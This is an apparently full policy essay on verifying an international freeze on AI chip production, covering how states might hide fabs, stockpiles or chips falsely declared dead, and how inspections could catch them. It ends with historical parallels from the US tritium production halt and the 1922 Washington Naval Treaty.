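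SemiAnalysis gave a much higher estimate, expecting Huawei to be able to make millions of chips in 2025. Researchers at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek found that Huawei's Ascend 910C performs 60% as well as an H100, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. At that rate, two million chips would equal 1.2 million H100s, which is three times the top of the Institute for Progress's range and eight times the bottom. The two estimates are for different years. SemiAnalysis also expected a shortage of HBM to limit Huawei's output in 2026, so part of the gap may be the difference between the processors Huawei can make and the complete chips it can sell.

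Even the lowest estimate is large enough to undermine a freeze. China has about 10% of the world's AI computing power, or roughly 3 million H100-equivalents. At a loss rate of 4% a year, it would lose about 124,000 of them annually. If Huawei secretly kept producing 155,000 a year, China's computing power would grow while everyone else's shrank.

Inspectors in China could start with memory plants, because HBM is in short supply. A large increase in processor production would not help Huawei much without memory to match, so inspectors could learn more from visiting a few memory plants than from touring every fab.

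Inspectors would also need access to whole sites. SemiAnalysis describes two neighbouring Chinese fab buildings joined by a bridge that carries wafers between them. One building works on advanced AI processors, and the United States restricts what it can buy. The other officially runs only older processes, so it can import equipment more freely. SemiAnalysis argues that the two are in practice one fab. An inspector who saw only the declared AI building could miss half of the production line. Baker and colleagues mention an IAEA practice that would help. IAEA inspectors check a facility's design and visit during construction to make sure that it has no hidden rooms or pipes. For China's existing fabs, inspectors would have to compare the plans with the finished buildings.

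### Could a country hide a whole fab?

Hiding an entire advanced fab would be much harder than hiding part of the production in a known one, because a hidden fab would need a large clean building, a constant supply of power and chemicals, and hundreds of specialised machines. Scher and Thiergart think that covertly building a whole chip supply chain would be very difficult, partly because only hundreds to thousands of people have the expertise for frontier AI, chip design or chip fabrication. Intelligence agencies would probably notice if many of them disappeared from their usual jobs.

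Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) argues that other countries could also discover a new fab by monitoring sales of lithography machines, and then require inspections there. This works best for EUV machines, which have a single supplier. China has already bought many of ASML's older machines, and SMIC has used them to make AI chips, so monitoring new sales would miss some of its capacity. In December 2025, Reuters reported that a secret Chinese project had built a prototype EUV machine in Shenzhen. The prototype had not yet made working chips, but the project had apparently kept it out of the news for most of a year.

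Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that controls on fabs are sufficient today. They think a secret fab can't make frontier AI chips because it would have to be too large and complex, and they expect this to hold for the next few years. But they worry that better algorithms will reduce the computing power needed to build a dangerous AI system. An agreement would then have to forbid smaller and smaller amounts of computing, and a less advanced secret fab would be enough to break it.

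The number of wafers needed is a weak barrier to secret production. If half of the 60 processors on a wafer work, 100,000 H100s need about 3,300 wafers, which a small line starting 1,000 wafers a month could start in a little over three months. A thousand H100s need about 33 wafers. A secret fab can't easily avoid needing a long list of machines, because making even one wafer takes almost all of them. But if a violation required less computing power, slower chips made with older processes would be enough, and many more companies and countries have the machines and skills to make those.

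Koopmanschap and Barten expect hidden data centres to become impossible to find before hidden fabs do, because fabs are larger and more conspicuous. They recommend tracking chipmaking equipment to make fab controls last longer. Scher and Thiergart add that highly capable AI systems might find other ways to make chips, which could shorten how long tracking today's equipment is enough.

This analysis leaves out how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement. Koopmanschap and Barten assume that governments apply the controls properly, so their conclusion is stronger for smugglers and private companies than for a state that cheats. For now, a government that wanted to cheat would probably find it easier to use a known fab, because the fab already has the machines and staff, and deliveries to it would not look unusual.

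### How soon a closed factory could restart

A party could also obey the freeze for years, then leave the agreement and reopen its factories. The restart time would depend on the condition of the production lines. An advanced wafer usually spends three to five months in the fab, and packaging and testing can add another six weeks. Even a line in perfect condition would need about four to six months to produce its first finished AI chips.

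Past accidents suggest how long an idle production line takes to restart. Samsung's fab in Austin, Texas, lost power during a winter storm in February 2021 and needed about six weeks to return to nearly normal production. A month after the storm, a fire damaged the chipmaker Renesas's fab in Naka, Japan. Renesas restarted production within a month and regained full capacity after about three months. Both companies had their staff on hand and strong reasons to hurry, so a fab that had been idle for years would probably take longer.

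Longer closures are rarer. Renesas closed its factory in Kofu, Japan, in 2014. It decided in 2022 to reopen the factory and did so in April 2024, with new machines for larger wafers. Intel left the shell of Fab 42 in Arizona empty for several years, announced in 2017 that it would equip it, and began production there in 2020. Neither case shows how well an EUV line would survive in storage, so the third row of this table is only a rough guess.

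| Condition of the factory | Time to restart the line | Time to the first finished AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Making other chips, AI masks kept | Almost none | 4–6 months |
| Idle, with staff and machines ready | 1–3 months | 5–9 months |
| Mothballed, with machines in place | 1–2 years | 1.5–2.5 years |
| Building empty, new machines needed | 2–4 years | 2.5–4.5 years |

A freeze that covers only AI chips (the first row) would leave the fabs in constant use, so it would give the least warning of a restart, unless the HBM and packaging lines had closed.

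Resuming production could quickly undo years of attrition. At a loss rate of 4% a year, a stock of 31 million H100-equivalents would lose about 5.6 million in five years. Factories producing at the rate of the year to mid-2026 would replace those in three and a half months. If the factories had been kept idle but ready, the world could regain its original computing power about a year after the decision to restart.

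No single country controls all of those factories. TSMC makes some of Nvidia's processors in Arizona, but the United States would still need help from Taiwan and South Korea to turn large numbers of them into finished chips. China could restart its whole supply chain on its own, and so with less warning, but it would start from a much lower output. The United States could therefore build up far more computing power if its allies cooperated.

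The draft treaty does little to slow a restart of AI chip production. Under Article VI, monitoring of a factory ends once inspectors have overseen its closure or its conversion to other work. That may be reasonable for a plant that has lost its machines, but inspectors would have to stay at a fab that has only switched to phone processors, because it could return to making AI chips the fastest.

Scher and colleagues are stricter about equipment and would require the whole Executive Council to approve any transfer of AI chipmaking machines between parties, because a country could otherwise join the treaty, build up a supply chain and then withdraw. A freeze could go further by having inspectors dismantle the machines that stack HBM and package AI chips. Destroying the masks would help less, since a company that still had the design files could make new ones within months. ASML could also stop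 servicing EUV machines in closed fabs, so that the machines would need extensive repairs before anyone could use them again.

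## Stockpiled and undeclared chips

A party could break a freeze without reopening a factory if it had set aside enough chips beforehand. It could raise production while governments were still negotiating, store unfinished processors and memory, and leave some chips out of its declaration. Once the freeze began, it could report working chips as dead and keep them. A party's undeclared reserve is the chips and components it holds without declaring them.

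### How a reserve gains value

Suppose that a party begins with 100 chips, stores five of them in secret without power, and declares the other 95. The hidden chips barely age in storage. When the declared stock has fallen to a tenth of its original size, or 9.5 chips, the reserve's share of what remains is

5 / (9.5 + 5) = 34%

If a party hides a twentieth of its chips and keeps them all working, their share of its computing power rises to about a third once only a tenth of the declared chips still work. If it hides a share h of its chips and a fraction s of the declared ones still work, the hidden chips provide h / (h + (1 − h)s) of its remaining computing power.

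If the count had missed 5% of the chips, a deal to destroy 90% of the counted chips would produce the same result immediately. Attrition would take about 26 years at a loss rate of 9% a year, or 58 years at 4%, and inspectors could look for the hidden chips throughout that time. The table shows how the hidden share grows for a party that starts with 5% of its chips in storage.

| How the declared chips are lost | Hidden share after 5 years | Hidden share after 10 years |
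|---|---|---|
| 4% a year | 6% | 7% |
| 9% a year | 8% | 11% |
| 4% a year to age 6, then 20% | 6% | 15% |
| 30% a year | 19% | 51% |

If chips fail slowly, an undeclared 5% reserve changes little in the first decade. The reserve matters most when the declared stock shrinks fast, so a more effective freeze also increases what a party can gain by cheating.

In percentage terms, China would also need a much more precise count of American chips than the United States would need of Chinese ones. If the United States holds 72% of a world stock of 31 million H100-equivalents, 5% of its chips is about 1.1 million, more than a third of China's entire stock.

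A far smaller reserve would be enough to break a ban on large training runs. Scher and colleagues calculate that even 1,000 H100-equivalents could reach their draft treaty's training limit in about 12 days. A party with such a reserve would first have to connect the chips to electricity and cooling. Each chip that fails in a declared data centre frees a slot that already has both, so a party that left the agreement could install its reserve there without building anything new.

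### Stockpiling while the talks go on

Arms negotiations can be slow. The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated on and off for nine years before agreeing on the START nuclear treaty of 1991. Factories would keep making AI chips during talks on a freeze, and each month of production would take many months of attrition to undo.

A party could also make more AI chips than it otherwise would. TSMC's most advanced lines are already full, but a chipmaker can switch some of its capacity from phone processors to AI processors. SemiAnalysis reported in 2025 that Huawei's AI processors took up a relatively small share of SMIC's capacity because phone processors were better business, and that this share could change quickly.

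Chinese companies have stocked up on chips before new US export controls, and this is the best evidence of how companies react to an approaching deadline. In August 2023 the Financial Times reported that Baidu, ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba had ordered $5 billion of Nvidia chips, partly because they feared tighter controls. About 100,000 A800 chips, worth $1 billion, were due that year and the rest of the order in 2024. The United States restricted the A800 in October 2023, before most of the order was due.

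Buyers of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) had more warning. Bloomberg learned in August 2024 that the United States planned to restrict HBM sales to China, and the rule took effect that December. AI Frontiers' *High-Bandwidth Memory* reports that in the last month before the rule took effect, Huawei and other Chinese companies stockpiled 7 million Samsung HBM chips, probably worth more than $1 billion. SemiAnalysis estimates that Chinese firms accumulated about 11.4 million stacks from Samsung before the controls, according to Design & Reuse's *China's AI Chip Ambitions Limited by HBM Memory Supply, Notes Report*. That total probably includes the 7 million.

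These companies were losing access to foreign suppliers that kept producing for everyone else. Before a freeze, all parties would want to stockpile at once, and competition for the same factories would limit how much each could get. But a country with its own factories would not have to buy from anyone, so its extra chips might never appear in a foreign company's sales records.

An agreement could remove the incentive to rush chip production by setting a cut-off date that falls before the talks begin. Parties would have to surrender any chip made after that date or store it under seal. Governments similarly apply some tax changes from the day they announce them, so that nobody has time to avoid them. The HBM rule had no such cut-off, which gave buyers time to stockpile.

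A cut-off date would be expensive for chip owners. If the talks lasted a year and production continued at its recent pace, owners would have to give up about 19 million H100-equivalents, worth roughly $300 billion at the price of Nvidia's racks. They would demand compensation or lobby against the deal. Under a replacement cap, it would be cheaper to let owners use the extra chips but subtract them from the replacements they could buy later. Either method depends on knowing when each chip was made, and a factory could backdate its records. A government that proposed a cut-off date would also reveal that it was considering a freeze, so some stockpiling would probably happen before the date.

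### Unfinished processors and memory

A party can also store the parts of chips and assemble them later. Huawei built up the largest known store of this kind. Export controls barred it from using TSMC, but it obtained Ascend processor dies (bare pieces of silicon cut from a wafer) that TSMC had made for intermediaries. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, put the number at more than 2 million, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly acquired two million Ascend 910 AI chips from TSMC*. SemiAnalysis puts it at more than 2.9 million. TSMC's production records alone would not have revealed the store, because they presumably listed the correct number of wafers but named the wrong customer.

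Each Ascend 910C, Huawei's more advanced chip, needs two of these dies and eight stacks of memory. If SemiAnalysis is right, Huawei had enough dies for about 1.45 million 910Cs and enough Samsung memory for about 1.4 million. At 60% of an H100's performance each, 1.4 million 910Cs would equal about 840,000 H100s, more than a quarter of China's current computing power.

Huawei used these parts over about two years. SemiAnalysis estimates that Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascend chips in 2024 and projected 805,000 for 2025, including some with dies from SMIC. Huawei used stored dies in both years, and analysts expected them to run out within nine months, according to The Decoder's *Huawei's AI chip production boom reportedly faces a critical shortage*. Bloomberg's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025) reports that the research firm TechInsights took apart several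 910Cs in 2025 and found TSMC dies and an older generation of HBM. The companies that made these parts could no longer legally supply them to Huawei.

During a production freeze, a party with a stockpile of finished wafers could skip the months of fabrication and would only need to package and test the chips. The wafers are also easy to hide, since those for 100,000 H100s would fit in about 130 portable pods.

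The draft treaty's register covers AI chips but not separate memory stacks, so inspectors would need another list for the stock in the warehouses of chipmakers, packaging firms and distributors. Nvidia alone had $21 billion of unsold or undelivered inventory at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, which excludes that inventory from its estimates of who owns the world's AI chips.

Unlike finished chips, stored dies and memory must be packaged before they can be used, so dismantling the packaging lines would make a hidden store of parts almost useless. A replacement cap would require keeping some lines open, so inspectors would also have to check that every part entering them came from the declared supply.

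### Checking a declaration against the records

Inspectors can check a declaration by subtracting the chips a party has sold or provably lost from those it has made or bought. The result should equal the number of chips it can show. If a company bought 100,000 chips, sold none, has certificates for 6,000 destroyed ones, and shows inspectors 91,000, then 3,000 are missing.

Megaspeed, a cloud provider in Singapore, has already raised suspicions because it allegedly had tens of thousands fewer chips in its data centres than it had ordered from Nvidia. The missing chips may have gone to China.

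Koopmanschap and Barten used Epoch AI's data to see how much of this check could be done worldwide with public information. Of 20.2 million AI chips, Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million to the companies that owned them. Another 1.12 million belonged to Chinese owners as a group, and the remaining 3.36 million to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown buyers. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could probably trace many of these too, which would leave about a million chips unaccounted for, or 5% of the total, the same share as in the reserve calculation above.

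Even the count of 15.7 million traced chips is an estimate, because Epoch AI did not follow individual chips. It divided up Nvidia's sales using mainly Nvidia's statements about its revenue, analysts' estimates and the capital spending of large customers. It also assumed that Nvidia had not credited its biggest customers with chips that went to mainland China. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* shows roughly who bought the chips but doesn't cover where they are. In a separate search for large data centres, Epoch AI had found sites that held only 15% of the chips.

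Smuggling shows how large the errors in counting chips can be. Epoch AI estimates that between 300,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents reached mainland China in 2024 and 2025 in breach of US export controls. The gap between those two figures is about three times China's official purchases from Nvidia since 2022, which came to about 400,000. Most of the smuggled chips seem to have passed through server assemblers or smaller cloud companies in Asia. In 2026 US prosecutors accused several employees of the server maker Supermicro of shipping at least $500 million of Nvidia servers to China.

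Governments could count much more accurately because they can demand sales records. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, propose a census based on chipmakers' records. They expect it to reach very high coverage fairly easily, because a few multinational companies hold most of the chips and export controls already require records. But they think it would be very hard to find every chip or prove that no secret government data centre exists, since governments can press companies to falsify their records.

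That is a strong reason to make the baseline count early, before anyone has much to gain from false records. Scher and colleagues want governments to start tracking domestic clusters above 1,000 H100-equivalents before the treaty takes effect. Companies' ordinary invoices, tax filings and shipping documents from before the treaty would be hard to rewrite later, because suppliers and customers in other countries would have copies.

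A census also goes out of date, so Article V of the draft treaty would require a register listing the type, location and serial number of the chips in every covered cluster. Parties would update it at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes holding the last recorded owner responsible for a chip that disappears, and argues that random audits would probably be enough to catch large-scale diversion. If 1% of registered chips are missing, an inspector who asks to see 300 chosen at random has a 95% chance of finding at least one missing.

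Audits of this kind sample only registered chips, so they miss any chip its owner never registered. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes closing this gap for new chips by recording them at the factory and at each change of owner. Inspectors would still depend on old sales records for the millions of chips already sold.

Security hardware would not help much either. Aarne and Petrie suggest that future chips could log when they are switched off, so that owners would have to explain long gaps. Today's chips lack this feature, and a freeze would stop production of new chips that could include it, so engineers would have to add it to existing ones.

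The draft's timetable leaves a smaller gap, because an appendix allows two years to register clusters of between 16 and 100 H100-equivalents, despite the 120-day deadline in Article V. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a staged process might give states more chances to hide chips. But a party would need at least 1,000 such clusters to hide 100,000 H100-equivalents, so the delay matters more for small private owners than for a government's main reserve.

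### Finding hidden sites

When records don't account for every chip, inspectors have to search for the missing ones. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that data centres above about 10,000 H100-equivalents (around 10 megawatts) are mostly detectable if nobody is trying to conceal them. Smaller ones are much harder to detect. If a party tries to conceal its sites, they think nobody can rule out hidden data centres of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although one at the top of that range would be difficult to hide.

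The main clue to an undeclared site is its cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents needs only about 2,000 square metres of floor space, but it typically has large cooling towers or water-cooled chillers. Only 3% of American commercial buildings below 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so a small building with several stands out in satellite images. A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents can use the same air-cooled units as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 H100-equivalents fit in a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning.

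The 10,000 threshold is based on one open study, as Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge. Joshua Clymer's data centre classifier found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four of the smaller ones. Four misses are weak evidence of where the detection limit lies. Intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites, and a government might hide larger ones by disguising their cooling equipment.

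A government could also split its chips between sites. Scher and Thiergart think a state could probably hide clusters of 5,000 chips. Each cluster would draw about 6 megawatts, the same as 5,500 American homes. Twenty clusters could supply 100,000 chips for one training run if developers learned to train efficiently across distant data centres. Scher and Thiergart think a government would accept 30% higher costs in return for secrecy.

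Some proposed hiding places, such as the seabed, are less practical. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) examines whether a state could train a model there with 100,000 H100-equivalents. Power and cooling would be manageable, but the network connections need frequent repairs by hand, and technicians can't enter a sealed capsule. The state would also need pressure hulls like those of submarines, and ships that can lay heavy power cables. Perhaps 20 to 30 such ships exist, and other countries could track them. The paper concludes that underground sites and disguised industrial buildings are more likely.

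A reserve of unpowered chips would be even harder to find. Thermal cameras and electricity records can reveal a running data centre, but chips in storage use no electricity and give off no heat. They also take up little space. About 560 of Nvidia's 72-GPU Blackwell racks have the computing power of 100,000 H100s, and packed together they would cover roughly 400 square metres, less than a basketball court. Inspectors would probably have to find such a reserve through documents or informants.

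### Inspections and informants

Inspectors need to get inside a suspected building before anyone can empty it. Article X of the draft treaty provides for challenge inspections, in which the host country must open a suspected site within 24 hours. During that time, other parties may watch the site, and officials may search people and vehicles leaving it.

But the Executive Council has to approve each inspection by consensus. Its first members would be the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own territory. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, on which Scher and colleagues modelled the procedure, an inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the convention's council vote to stop it. Even with that easier rule, no country requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years. An AI agreement should at least prevent the suspected party from voting.

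The draft also allows at most 20 challenge inspections a year in any one country. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 megawatts, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. These totals leave out warehouses and other buildings where a party could store chips. Twenty inspections are enough to follow up good leads but not to search a large country.

Informants could supply leads on concealed chips. Article X would protect them from retaliation and offer them and their families asylum, but it does not promise them money. Scher and colleagues mention payment as an option, but warn that other governments may see it as paying citizens to betray their countries. Even a generous reward would be small compared with the price of the chips. At $3 million each, 560 Blackwell racks cost about $1.7 billion, so a reward of 1% of their value would be $17 million.

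Storing chips secretly takes fewer people than running a secret data centre, which needs engineers, electricians and a steady supply of parts. Baker and colleagues suggest using the records of companies that supply data centres with specialised equipment, but a warehouse needs little such equipment. A few trusted guards could look after the chips for years. More people would know about the purchase, the transport and the false paperwork, so investigators would do best to focus on the period when the party built its stockpile.

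### Chips reported as dead

A party could also build a hidden reserve during the freeze by reporting declared chips as dead while they still work. If it has 10 million H100-equivalents and 4% fail each year, it will report about 1.8 million as dead over five years. If a tenth of those reports are false, it gains a reserve of 180,000. Even honest reports carry some risk, because technicians can repair some dead chips and take working parts from others.

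Paragraph 7 of Article V guards against this by counting a chip as working until the treaty body certifies its destruction. Owners may not destroy chips without supervision, and they need permission to salvage or sell the parts.

Requiring owners to hand in dead chips brings back some of the supervised destruction that the scheme was supposed to avoid. At a failure rate of 4%, owners worldwide would hand in the equivalent of about 1.2 million H100s each year, or roughly 3,400 a day. The treaty body would need secure sites where staff could receive, identify and destroy the chips. Governments that had built such sites could also use them to destroy working chips if they later decided that attrition was too slow.

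Staff would have to check that each chip handed in was the one on the register. A completely dead chip can't confirm its identity electronically, so a party could put a working chip's serial number on a broken one, hand that in and keep the working chip. Inspectors could compare a sample of chips with the manufacturer's records, including marks on the silicon that are harder to copy than a label.

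Owners would also need a reason to hand in dead chips. Under a replacement cap, each certificate could entitle them to buy a new chip. Under a freeze, they would gain nothing by handing chips in, and they could use the broken ones for spare parts. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments buy broken chips at a reduced price. That price would have to exceed the value of the parts, which would rise as spares became scarce.

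The stock would also shrink faster if the treaty body rarely allowed owners to reuse salvaged parts, because they could repair fewer chips. Allowing reuse freely would keep more chips in service, but inspectors would have to track loose processors and memory as well as whole chips.

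## What earlier production stops did to existing stocks

Governments have stopped making dangerous things before while leaving many existing ones in use. The closest parallel to a chip freeze is tritium, a warhead ingredient that decays by itself, which the United States stopped making in 1988. In the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, five countries paused building battleships. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, countries ended most production of several ozone-damaging chemicals, but owners could keep using equipment that already contained them.

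### Tritium and the "built-in deadline"

A few grams of tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen, make the plutonium or uranium in an exploding warhead react far more efficiently. Half of the tritium turns into helium every 12.3 years, a loss of about 5.5% a year, so technicians regularly have to replace the bottles that hold the gas. A country that stopped making tritium would have 75% of its supply left after five years and 57% after ten. The middle estimate for the loss of AI chips is slightly slower, with 82% left after five years and 67% after ten.

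Almost all American tritium came from reactors at the Savannah River Site in South Carolina. By August 1988 the three remaining reactors had shut down, and safety problems kept them closed. That October, the Los Angeles Times' *Tritium Supply Called Enough for Defense Needs* reported that the government was still extracting tritium from lithium it had already put through the reactors. Thomas Cochran of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, told the newspaper that technicians could also make a nine-month reserve last 18 months by refilling tritium bottles only halfway.

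Some arms control advocates wanted both superpowers to stop producing tritium. J. Carson Mark, a former head of the theoretical division at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, argued that its decay would then set a "built-in deadline" for negotiating arms cuts (Smith 1989, *Groups Urge Nuclear Arms Control By Limiting Production of Materials*). The Nuclear Control Institute, a Washington research group, estimated that the two countries would have to retire up to half of 25,000 warheads. The American Academy of Arts & Sciences' *The Tritium Factor* describes a workshop on whether the two countries could reduce their arsenals at the rate tritium decays.

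Even some supporters of disarmament opposed a ban on tritium production. NRDC and the Federation of American Scientists backed a ban on producing plutonium but objected that a tritium ban might not affect American and Soviet weapons equally. Weapons scientists warned that a country could design warheads that needed little or no tritium, or make tritium secretly in civilian or naval reactors. Linton Brooks of the National Security Council called the proposal "a technical solution to a political problem", since the cuts it forced might not make anyone safer.

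The party with the smaller stock has another reason to object. Smith recounts that from 1957 to 1970, the United States sought a halt to plutonium and enriched uranium production. The Soviet Union refused, pointing out that the Americans already had a much larger stockpile. China could make the same complaint about a chip freeze, because the American lead would stay at about seven to one if chips failed at the same rate everywhere.

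### How long the tritium lasted

Cochran, Paine and Norris (1991), in *Awash in Tritium*, calculated how long the United States could go without making more. The size of its supply was secret, so they inferred it from the plans for a backup reactor that was meant to be able to maintain the whole stockpile of about 23,000 warheads. The design implied an output of about 5.35 kg of tritium a year. If that amount just replaced what decayed, the stockpile needed

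5.35 kg / 0.055 ≈ 97 kg

or a little over 4 g per warhead, including gas in transit and in processing plants. They then estimated the actual supply, starting from 110 kg in 1986, adding production up to 1988, and subtracting decay and small commercial sales. Comparing the supply with the needs of a shrinking arsenal gave them the year in which production would have to restart. They checked their model against officials' public statements about when supplies would run short.

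| Planned US arsenal | Restart with no reserve | With a two-year reserve | With a five-year reserve |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 12,000 warheads from 2000 | 1999 | 1997 | 1994 |
| 6,200 warheads by 2010 | 2009 | 2007 | 2005 |
| 4,000 warheads by 2010 | 2014 | 2012 | 2010 |

The Department of Energy nevertheless wanted to restart a reactor in 1991, citing a five-year reserve requirement that had not existed before 1990. For the largest arsenal, this requirement alone brought the restart forward by five years, and Cochran and colleagues accused the department of inflating its needs. A replacement cap on chips would give parties a similar reason to overstate their needs if it let each produce what it said it needed. Tying new production to certified losses would be safer.

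The United States went 15 years without making tritium for weapons. It dismantled thousands of warheads after the Cold War and used their tritium to refill the rest. In August 1993, GAO, Congress's auditor, calculated in *Nuclear Materials* that recovered tritium and a five-year reserve would last until 2012. Rowberg (2001) wrote in *The Department of Energy's Tritium Production Program* that production would have to resume by 2005 if the arsenal stayed at the START I treaty level, or by 2011 if it fell to the lower START II level.

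Tritium production resumed in 2003, when Watts Bar, a civilian power station in Tennessee, loaded its first lithium rods for the weapons programme. A new plant at Savannah River began extracting the tritium in 2007. By then, nearly two thirds of the 1988 stock had decayed.

The US nuclear arsenal shrank faster than its tritium decayed. It fell from about 23,000 warheads in 1988 to 5,113 in September 2009, according to a count the government later declassified. That is 22% of the original number, while decay alone would have left 31% of the tritium. According to GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2010), the government had still not needed to draw on its tritium reserve. Nothing in the public record suggests that a tritium shortage forced the United States to retire any warheads. The end of the Cold War and arms treaties with Moscow did far more to shrink the arsenal.

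This experience suggests that owners give up their least important uses first and move what they save to the most important ones. Suppose a country uses a tenth of its AI chips to train its largest models. If it gave up every other use, it could keep training at full scale until 90% of its chips had failed, which would take more than 25 years even at a constant loss rate of 9% a year. In practice, it would not give up every other use, but the projects that most worry other governments would probably be the last to run short.

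Restarting production was slow. The government chose the Tennessee reactors in December 1998, more than eight years before the new plant extracted any tritium. *Quenching the Nuclear Stockpile's Thirst for Tritium* (Beldio, 2026) reports that the first harvest was only 223 grams. Tritium leaked from the rods into the cooling water faster than engineers had expected, so in 2010 the power station was loading 240 rods at a time instead of the planned 1,160. By 2025 engineers expected about 3,400 grams from an 18-month cycle of two reactors. The United States had lost its old reactors, needed a new method and was in no hurry, so a chip factory that had kept its machines could restart much faster. But the delays suggest that a dismantled production line can take years to replace, even with ample money and official support.

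### Decay and wear

Robert Kelley revived the case for a tritium cut-off treaty in a 2020 commentary for SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm. Kelley thinks nuclear powers would accept the treaty more easily than immediate disarmament, because it would take effect slowly enough for them to watch how it worked and leave if dissatisfied. Their tritium would all decay at the same rate. They would move what remained to their most important weapons, and after 25 years three quarters of the warheads that use tritium could be gone. Without tritium in its first stage, a British Trident warhead's yield would fall from about 100 kilotons to 0.3 kilotons, according to Kelley.

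Some of the objections from 1989 remain. Kelley expects India and Pakistan to be the hardest countries to persuade, because both are expanding their arsenals. Some of their weapons may also not use tritium, which would make the treaty less useful. In *Dealing with the civilian/military ambivalence toward tritium* (2004), Kalinowski notes that a simple warhead can work without tritium, although the total yield of existing arsenals would be about ten times lower without it. In *Tritium's Challenge to Disarmament Irreversibility*, Rahman warns that a government could make tritium secretly in a research reactor or an accelerator, and that legitimate work on fusion energy would make inspection harder.

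AI chips may wear out at an average rate similar to that of tritium's decay, but their owners can slow the losses by cooling chips better, running them less or repairing them. Nobody can slow tritium's decay, and its rate is the same in every country and every year, so negotiators could calculate decades ahead how much of today's tritium each side would have left. Chip losses would be harder to predict, because chips of different designs and ages fail at different rates and a hidden flaw could affect one party much more than another.

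The difference matters most for hidden reserves. A secret stockpile of tritium would be useful for years, so Kelley goes too far in calling one pointless because tritium keeps decaying. But the stockpile would decay at the same rate as the declared supply, so a party that hid 5% of its tritium would still be hiding 5% of what remained after nine tenths had decayed. A hidden store of unpowered chips would instead make up a growing share of the party's total as its declared chips wore out.

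A shortage of chips would also affect AI more gradually than a lack of tritium affects a boosted warhead, because there is no point at which the remaining chips suddenly become almost useless. A developer that loses a tenth of its chips can train a slightly smaller model, wait longer for the result, or find a more efficient method.

Even for warheads, a country's tritium supply is an imperfect guide to how many it can keep. *Beyond Byproduct* (Loy 2025) puts the American production target at about 1.9 kg a year for roughly 3,700 warheads. Tritium decays at 5.5% a year, so that would sustain a stock of about 35 kg, or 9 g per warhead, more than twice the 1991 estimate. Some of the new tritium may be going into reserves. GAO reported in 2010 that retiring more warheads was unlikely to reduce demand by much, but the reasons are classified.

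Inspectors could monitor tritium production in some ways that would not work for chips. Loy (2025), in *How Military Tritium Production in Civilian Reactors Can Further Non-proliferation Goals*, explains that tritium in a site's waste can reveal roughly how much the site has produced. Kelley suggests adding tritium detectors to the worldwide network of air samplers used to detect nuclear tests. A chip factory that secretly resumed production would release nothing that distinguished AI processors from phone processors.

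### The battleship holiday

The United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy signed the Washington Naval Treaty in February 1922. It dealt mainly with capital ships, meaning battleships and battlecruisers. With a few exceptions, the five countries agreed not to start building any for ten years from November 1921. After that, they could replace a ship 20 years after its completion, and could begin work on the replacement after 17. The treaty also capped total replacement tonnage at 525,000 tons each for the United States and Britain, 315,000 for Japan, and 175,000 each for France and Italy. The London Naval Treaty of 1930 extended the pause in construction until the end of 1936.

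Negotiators at the 1921–22 Washington Naval Conference agreed to scrap existing ships rather than wait for them to wear out. US Secretary of State Charles Evans Hughes opened the conference by proposing that the three largest navies scrap 66 capital ships, finished or under construction, totaling almost 1.9 million tons. The final treaty kept most of this plan. Owners had six months after the treaty took effect to make the condemned ships unfit for combat, and 18 months to finish disposing of them. Accidents removed almost none of the remaining ships, although the French battleship *France* hit a rock and sank in 1922. When governments wanted fewer ships in 1930, they again agreed on which ones to give up. Britain went from 20 capital ships to 15, the United States from 18 to 15, and Japan from ten to nine.

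Since the navies couldn't build new battleships, they improved the old ones. The treaty let them add as much as 3,000 tons to each ship for protection against aircraft and submarines, and they often fitted new boilers and better aiming equipment during the same refits. The American battleship *Texas* entered service in 1914 and shelled German positions in Normandy in 1944, ten years past the treaty's replacement age. Japan's *Kongō*, completed in 1913, was faster after its second rebuilding in the 1930s than when it was new, reaching about 30 knots. Chip owners could similarly improve the software, cooling and network connections of old hardware, so the useful work from each H100-equivalent could rise during a freeze even as the number of them fell.

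Navies also built more of what the treaty left unrestricted. A warship counted as a capital ship if it exceeded 10,000 tons (unless it was an aircraft carrier) or had guns larger than eight inches, and countries could build unlimited smaller cruisers. All five countries soon built cruisers at or near both limits. The 1930 treaty capped the number of cruisers with eight-inch guns, so the United States, Britain and Japan turned to large cruisers with guns of about six inches. Japan designed its *Mogami* class to take eight-inch guns later, and fitted them in 1939 and 1940, after the treaties had expired. Under a chip freeze, the equivalent would be a gaming card just below the performance limit, whose design the manufacturer could quickly turn into an AI chip.

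The battlecruiser *Hiei* shows why a ship or chip should be destroyed before it stops counting toward a limit. Japan agreed in 1930 to disarm it and keep it for training. Workers removed one of its four gun turrets, its side armour and some of its boilers. Japan began rebuilding it when the treaties were about to expire, and by early 1940 it was a fully armed battleship again. An AI chip with its power connector removed would be much easier to restore.

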